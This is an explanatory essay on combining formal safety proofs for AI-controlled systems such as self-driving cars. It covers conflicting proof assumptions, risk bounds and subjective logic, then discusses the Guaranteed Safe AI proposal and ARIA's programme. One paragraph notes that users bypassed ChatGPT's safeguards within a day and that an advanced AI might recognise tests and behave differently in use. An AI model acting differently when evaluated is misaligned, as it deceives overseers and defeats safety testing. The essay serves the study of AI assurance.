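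Engineers can easily overlook the requirement that all the proofs use the same S, because they often add software to make one assertion provable. Suppose they add an override that brakes hard whenever a pedestrian might be near. The new proof about pedestrians includes the override, but an older proof that the car never skids does not. The override can brake in a bend, so the older proof no longer applies to the car.

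### Assumptions that cannot all hold

Even within one model, each proof may need its own assumptions. Write Aᵢ for the assumptions behind assertion i. Each bridging proof then has this form:

for every f: if ψᵢ(f), then Φᵢ holds in every run of W(S(f)) that satisfies Aᵢ

The joint claim is that if N has all the network properties, then Φ₁ to Φₙ all hold in every run that satisfies all of A₁ to Aₙ. Adding an assertion with new assumptions can therefore shrink the set of runs the claim covers, but never enlarge it.

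Here is an example with two assertions about a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

- **Φ₁: the car never hits a stationary obstacle.** The proof assumes that the sensor reports every obstacle at least 30 metres ahead, that the car starts braking within 0.2 seconds, and that full braking of 8 m/s² is always available. The car travels 4 metres before it brakes and 25 metres while braking, so it stops after 29 metres.
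- **Φ₂: the car behind never hits this one.** The proof assumes that the car behind is 25 metres back at the same speed, reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s². It also assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The front car then stops in 50 metres and the other in 70, so 5 of the 25 metres remain.

Both proofs are correct. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, while the car behind needs 70. The gap would have to be at least 45 metres, but it is only 25.

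How the engineers enforce the limit of 4 m/s² determines which runs the joint claim covers. If they fit a limiter to the brakes, full braking is never available, so no run satisfies both sets of assumptions. The joint claim is then vacuously true, as it would be even for a car that drove straight at every obstacle. Without a limiter, both sets of assumptions hold only in runs where the car never needs to brake hard, so the joint claim covers ordinary driving but not a run in which an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead.

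If the same conflict were between two network properties, a neural solver would expose it. If ψ₁ required an output of 8 and ψ₂ forbade anything above 4 for the same input, no network could satisfy both, and at least one check would fail. When the conflict is between assumptions, every check can succeed, because each bridging proof is checked separately. Engineers can look for such conflicts by constructing example runs that satisfy all the assumptions. They need a run for each hazard in which that hazard actually arises, because a drive along an empty road would satisfy the assumptions even if they conflict when a hazard is present.

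With braking limited to 4 m/s², the car needs 54 metres to stop, so a sensor that reports obstacles at that distance would satisfy both proofs. Alternatively, the car could keep the existing sensor and slow down to 14.7 metres per second (53 km/h), from which it can stop within 30 metres. If neither option is acceptable, someone has to decide which assertion to relax, for example by allowing harder braking when there is a person in the road. Mathematics can't settle that decision, because it is about whom to protect.

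### When one proof may rely on another

An assumption of one proof may be the conclusion of another. Suppose one proof shows that the car is in its lane if its speed is below 20, and another shows that its speed is below 20 if it is in its lane. If both refer to the same moment, using each to supply the other's assumption is circular. A car travelling at 30 outside its lane satisfies both statements, because neither condition holds.

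The proofs can support each other if each uses only what was true earlier:

- At the start, the car is in its lane and its speed is below 20.
- If both are true at step t, the car is in its lane at step t + 1.
- If both are true at step t, its speed is below 20 at step t + 1.

Both conditions then hold at every step, by the same kind of induction as in the crosswind proof. Together they form an invariant, even if neither is one alone.

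The timing in the model has to match the software. If the lane-keeping software and the speed controller each use the other's latest output, they depend on each other within a single step and the circularity returns. Having one of them use the other's output from the previous step removes it.

In continuous time there is no next step, so the proofs must also rule out both conditions failing at the same instant. The dosing proof by Daggitt and colleagues avoids this by using induction over doses, and it takes the limit between doses from the shape of the concentration curve.

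That proof also shows how an assertion can discharge one assumption and leave others unproved. The safety theorem proves that the drug concentration stays within the range the solver checked, but nothing proves the same for the patient's temperature, so that remains an assumption of the joint claim.

### Adding up the risk

Assumptions about the real world can fail. Suppose that a car has three assertions, which depend on three assumptions with these invented failure rates:

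| Assumption | Violations per million hours | Assertions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error stays within its limit | 20 | obstacle, road edge, car behind |
| Brakes deliver what the software requests | 1 | obstacle |
| Other drivers behave as modelled | 10 | obstacle, car behind |

By the union bound, the probability that an assertion loses its guarantee in a given hour is at most the sum of the probabilities that its assumptions fail. This limit is 31 in a million for the obstacle assertion, 20 for the road edge and 30 for the car behind. Adding the three gives a valid limit of 81 in a million, but it counts the sensor three times. Counting each assumption once gives a tighter limit of 31 in a million, or about one hour in 32,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would lose some guarantee about three times a day. The proofs would then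 no longer rule out a crash, though one wouldn't necessarily happen.

The sensor accounts for 20 of the 31, and a sensor fault removes all three guarantees at once. The sensor alone can therefore make all three assertions fail together up to 20 times in a million hours. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give about twice in 100 trillion hours, a billion times less often. Joint failures matter because one assertion often limits the damage when another fails. A car that brakes too late for an obstacle might still steer around it, but not if the same fault hides the edge of the road.

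*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that the failure probabilities of backups can be multiplied if the backups fail independently. If two detectors each fail in one hour in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours on average. If just 5% of each detector's failures have a shared cause, such as low sun, both fail together at least once in 200,000 hours on average. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the sources of uncertainty in such systems as entangled. Unpredictable surroundings, noisy sensors and unreliable perception may be listed separately, but bad weather can affect all three.

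Zhao's conservative estimate for two image classifiers that vote can be too high. In Zhao's example, one classifier withstands attacks on 80% of images and the other on 60%, and Zhao suggests using the lower figure, 60%, for the pair. But if the two fail on different images, and one confident wrong answer can outweigh a right one, the pair may withstand attacks on only 40%.

A calculated risk accounts only for an argument's stated premises. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) found a premise missing from an argument about pedestrian detection. Their network draws a box around each pedestrian, but the boxes are sometimes too small. Software therefore enlarges every box, in their example to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height. The argument's two stated premises were that the enlarged boxes cover the labelled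 boxes in all the training images and that the training images faithfully represent the conditions of use.

When Cheng and colleagues wrote this argument in a theorem prover, the conclusion didn't follow, because no premise stated that the human-drawn labels cover the pedestrians. (The proof also needed the obvious rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.) Methods that combine the confidence in each premise could have given the conclusion 100% confidence despite the missing premise. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined confidence as an upper limit.

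Another difficulty is their premise about the training images. Stated formally, the premise is that any relation between the network's output and the image that holds throughout the training set also holds in use. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong. Taken literally, it is true only if every image the car meets is already in the training set, so the completed proof is valid but covers almost no real driving.

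A premise can also have its implication in the wrong direction. In another of Zhao's examples, a system looks up documents before it answers a question. The rule is that if the system is truthful, then its data and document search have passed their checks. Deciding automatically whether to release the system requires the converse, that if the checks pass, the system is truthful. This completeness premise may well be false, since the system could find the right document and still misreport it.

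### Subjective logic and violated assumptions

The totals above count every violated assumption as a lost guarantee, though the system may still behave safely. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, include this possibility. They start from an ordinary rule of probability, in which A means that the assumptions hold:

P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe | A) + P(not A) × P(safe | not A)

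A complete deductive proof shows that P(safe | A) = 1 but gives no information about P(safe | not A). Evidence about the second probability has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of a monitor that switches the system off.

Herd and colleagues replace each probability with an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures they are:

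- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as results accumulate. The expected probability is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate. The base rate is the probability one would assign without any evidence, often 0.5.

Their example is a network that must recognise road signs for construction sites, so that an automated car can return control to its driver. In tests it recognised 500 of 510 signs. The assumptions are that the camera works properly and the weather is as specified, and the opinion about them ("very likely true with high confidence") comes from judgement. They had no evidence about whether the car would detect a violated assumption and switch the function off.

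| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| If they hold, the network recognises the signs | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| If they fail, the car switches the function off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The function meets its safety requirement | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

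The expected probability in the last row is too optimistic. Putting the other three expected probabilities into the ordinary formula gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94.

The difference seems to come from the base rate. The published figures fit if the logic calculates a new base rate of about 0.98 for the conclusion from two opinions, one about what happens when the assumptions hold and one about what happens when they fail. Only the first, which covers normal operation, contains evidence, so complete ignorance about a faulty camera counts almost like a 98% chance that the function stays safe.

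The lower limit has a similar problem, since it is 0.896 for the conclusion but only 0.78 for the assumptions. If the assumptions hold only 78% of the time, the evidence supports a probability of about 0.76 that the function meets its requirement, plus whatever the unproven switch-off adds.

A safety argument should count missing evidence as zero, which here gives an expected probability of 0.89. If tests then showed that the switch-off works in 90% of violations, the figure would rise to 0.97. The formula can be used this way to measure how much a monitor contributes.

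### The proposal for AI in general

All the systems in the table have one narrow task. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same form of argument for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. They call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI. Its world model corresponds to W and its safety specification to Φ. A verifier then produces a guarantee that others can audit, which may take one of three forms:

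- a proof that the system always meets the specification within the world model
- a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation
- an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing power increases

Their main argument is that tests cannot give enough assurance for systems that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave differently in use. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of quantitative theory, but engineers made bridges safer with calculated estimates and safety margins, not proofs about every possible load.

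Generality makes both the specification Φ and the world model W harder to write. A specification might state that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This one broad statement could replace the assertion list, but someone would have to define harm and causation mathematically, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is not easy in general. The world model would have to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, which is another completeness premise, about the world instead of the hazards.

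Critics object that nobody can build such a world model. For example, a precise proof that a DNA synthesis machine never makes a sequence harmful to people would need a model of what any sequence can do in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple bacterial cell, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of cells. The model would also need data about the body's initial state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. The effects of a chatbot's answer may be even harder to model, because they depend on who reads it and what that person does next.

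Another objection is that users can't easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them. They would have to inspect its circuits as well as its software, and with an online service they can inspect neither. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

Supporters reply that engineers can design systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. They also expect AI to make proofs much less work to write. Some supporters have a narrower goal than the critics suppose. They want to prove that software, cryptography and hardware can resist attacks by AI, whatever the AI is like.

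In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Dalrymple's co-author Max Tegmark describes a way to avoid reasoning about the network. An automated method extracts a trained network's algorithm as ordinary Python code. In a toy example, the algorithm was addition, and the researchers proved the code correct for all numbers. Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

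The modelling objection is strongest if the world model has to be precise, but most models in this field are cautious. The crosswind model allows every shift in the wind up to a limit rather than predicting it, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same kind of over-approximation where it is feasible. However, too much caution can make a proof impossible, as allowing for a 5% error in position did for HorizontalCAS. With a cautious model of the human body, the DNA machine might have to refuse every sequence not already known to be harmless. It could still be useful, but not for research on new sequences. Proofs that took less work wouldn't change this, because the difficulty is in the world model, W.

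The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has tried to carry out the proposal through a programme that Dalrymple directed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan included £18 million for a non-profit to develop machine-learning capabilities. Other teams were to apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

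In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use it, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. In January 2026, Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that the science needed to show that advanced AI is reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", as Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported. He recommended working to control and limit the harm in the meantime. He has since become the programme's technical advisor, and ARIA now plans to demonstrate the toolkit mainly in cybersecurity.

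ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about modelling. But modelling is easier in cybersecurity, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which people can describe exactly. W must still include those programs, so proving that a piece of software never triggers an undiscovered fault in someone else's server would require a model that includes that server's code.
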